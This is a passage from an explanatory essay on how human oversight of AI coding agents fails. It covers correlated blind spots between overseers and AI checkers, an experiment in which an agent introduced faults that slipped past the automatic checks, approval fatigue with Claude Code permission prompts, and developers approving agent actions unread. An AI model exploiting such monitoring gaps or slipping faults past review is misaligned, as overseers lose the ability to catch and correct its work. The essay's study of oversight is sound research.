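A decline in judgment is more harmful if the overseer comes to make the same mistakes as the AI. Suppose 10 of an AI's 100 proposals are bad. An overseer who catches 8 of them lets 2 through. Another, who has come to share the AI's blind spots, catches only 4 and lets 6 through. If the two overseers differ on only those 4 additional bad proposals, a manager who compared their decisions would find 96 percent agreement.

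Suppose a separate AI checker screens the proposals first and rejects 4 of the 10 bad ones. The checker has the same blind spots as the system that wrote the proposals.

| Overseer | Bad proposals let through without the checker | Bad proposals let through with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80 percent, errors unrelated to the AI's | 2 | 1.2 |
| Catches 40 percent, errors unrelated to the AI's | 6 | 3.6 |
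| Catches 40 percent, the same ones as the checker | 6 | 6 |

The overseers in the last two rows score the same on an unaided test, but one stops 2.4 of the 6 bad proposals that the checker misses and the other stops none. An employer therefore cannot tell from an accuracy score alone whether an overseer is worth having. The employer would also need to compare which errors the overseer misses with which errors the AI misses.

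No study has tracked whether overseers absorb an AI's blind spots over months of choosing among its proposals. In the experiments above, people adopted an AI's wrong answers for a few minutes, and the effect may not last once the AI is gone. A longer-term effect is still worth taking seriously, because the students who practiced with multiple-choice questions repeated wrong options a week later.

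### Finding faults that nothing flags

The most direct evidence that an overseer's own skill matters comes from a programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which a coding agent sometimes introduced faults that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants who rated themselves beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7 percent of these faults, compared with 39.1 percent for intermediate programmers and 57.1 percent for advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, unlike in human-plus-engine chess.

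The recordings also show where people went wrong. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Across 71 attempts at tasks with hidden faults, people did some extra checking in 65. They tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the fault. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and repaired the fault in 26. Two more repairs came about in other ways.

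The largest loss came when people had to think of something worth testing. A person who only chooses among finished programs may get little practice at this.

Attention also mattered. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent in the next three. Nobody becomes a much better programmer that quickly, so many must have been able to find more faults in the first round than they did. They may also have learned what kind of trap to expect.

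### What people check when they work with agents

Outside the laboratory, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93 percent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic also warns of "approval fatigue", the same inattention that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

The figure is consistent with that description but doesn't establish it. If 3 of 100 requests were harmful, a user who read every one carefully would approve 97. The important number is how many of the harmful requests users refuse, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

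Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the habits of new and experienced Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for when they need to step in.

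The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more sceptically, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but the agent still finishes more than nine turns in ten undisturbed. Some of the increase could also occur because an agent that doesn't stop for permission gives the user more occasions to interrupt. Only about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many serious mistakes either group caught.

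Interviews give a better idea of why people check some things and not others. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put effort into setting limits and planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing its code afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several took a sensible plan as a sign that the agent had done sensible work, which is risky if the agent departs from its plan.

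The 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were rushed, bored or confident in the AI. A run of successes made further checking seem less worthwhile. Some had decided not to check. "It is more of a discipline problem," one explained. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

### Decay or a sensible use of attention

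Much of this looks like a sensible use of limited attention. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who, using coding agents, went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading all of it would cancel the benefit of using an agent, so people have to decide which parts to read.

Developers who judged well which of an AI agent's requests to check would look most closely where mistakes are most dangerous. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found only partial signs of this. Developers were most careful with requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21 percent still often approved these without close review, and 36 percent did so for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of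 the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

Other answers are harder to reconcile with good allocation. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. People who gave agents more freedom didn't compensate with more safeguards. These are all self-reports, and people who know more about the risks may also be more honest about their lapses.

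None of this is evidence that anyone's judgment has decayed, since poorly directed attention is enough to explain the lapses. Wu's survey covered only one point in time, Anthropic's logs record behaviour but not skill, and nobody tested these users without AI.

Sensible choices about what to skip could still add up to a loss of understanding. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had let an agent write a program, and later took quite a while to change something as small as the font size because they didn't know the code. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, an experiment by Balepur and colleagues found that people who used a coding agent did better at first but understood the code less, and lost most of their lead when they had to extend the program without the agent. Their skills may not have declined, but they were overseeing a program they didn't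 know well.
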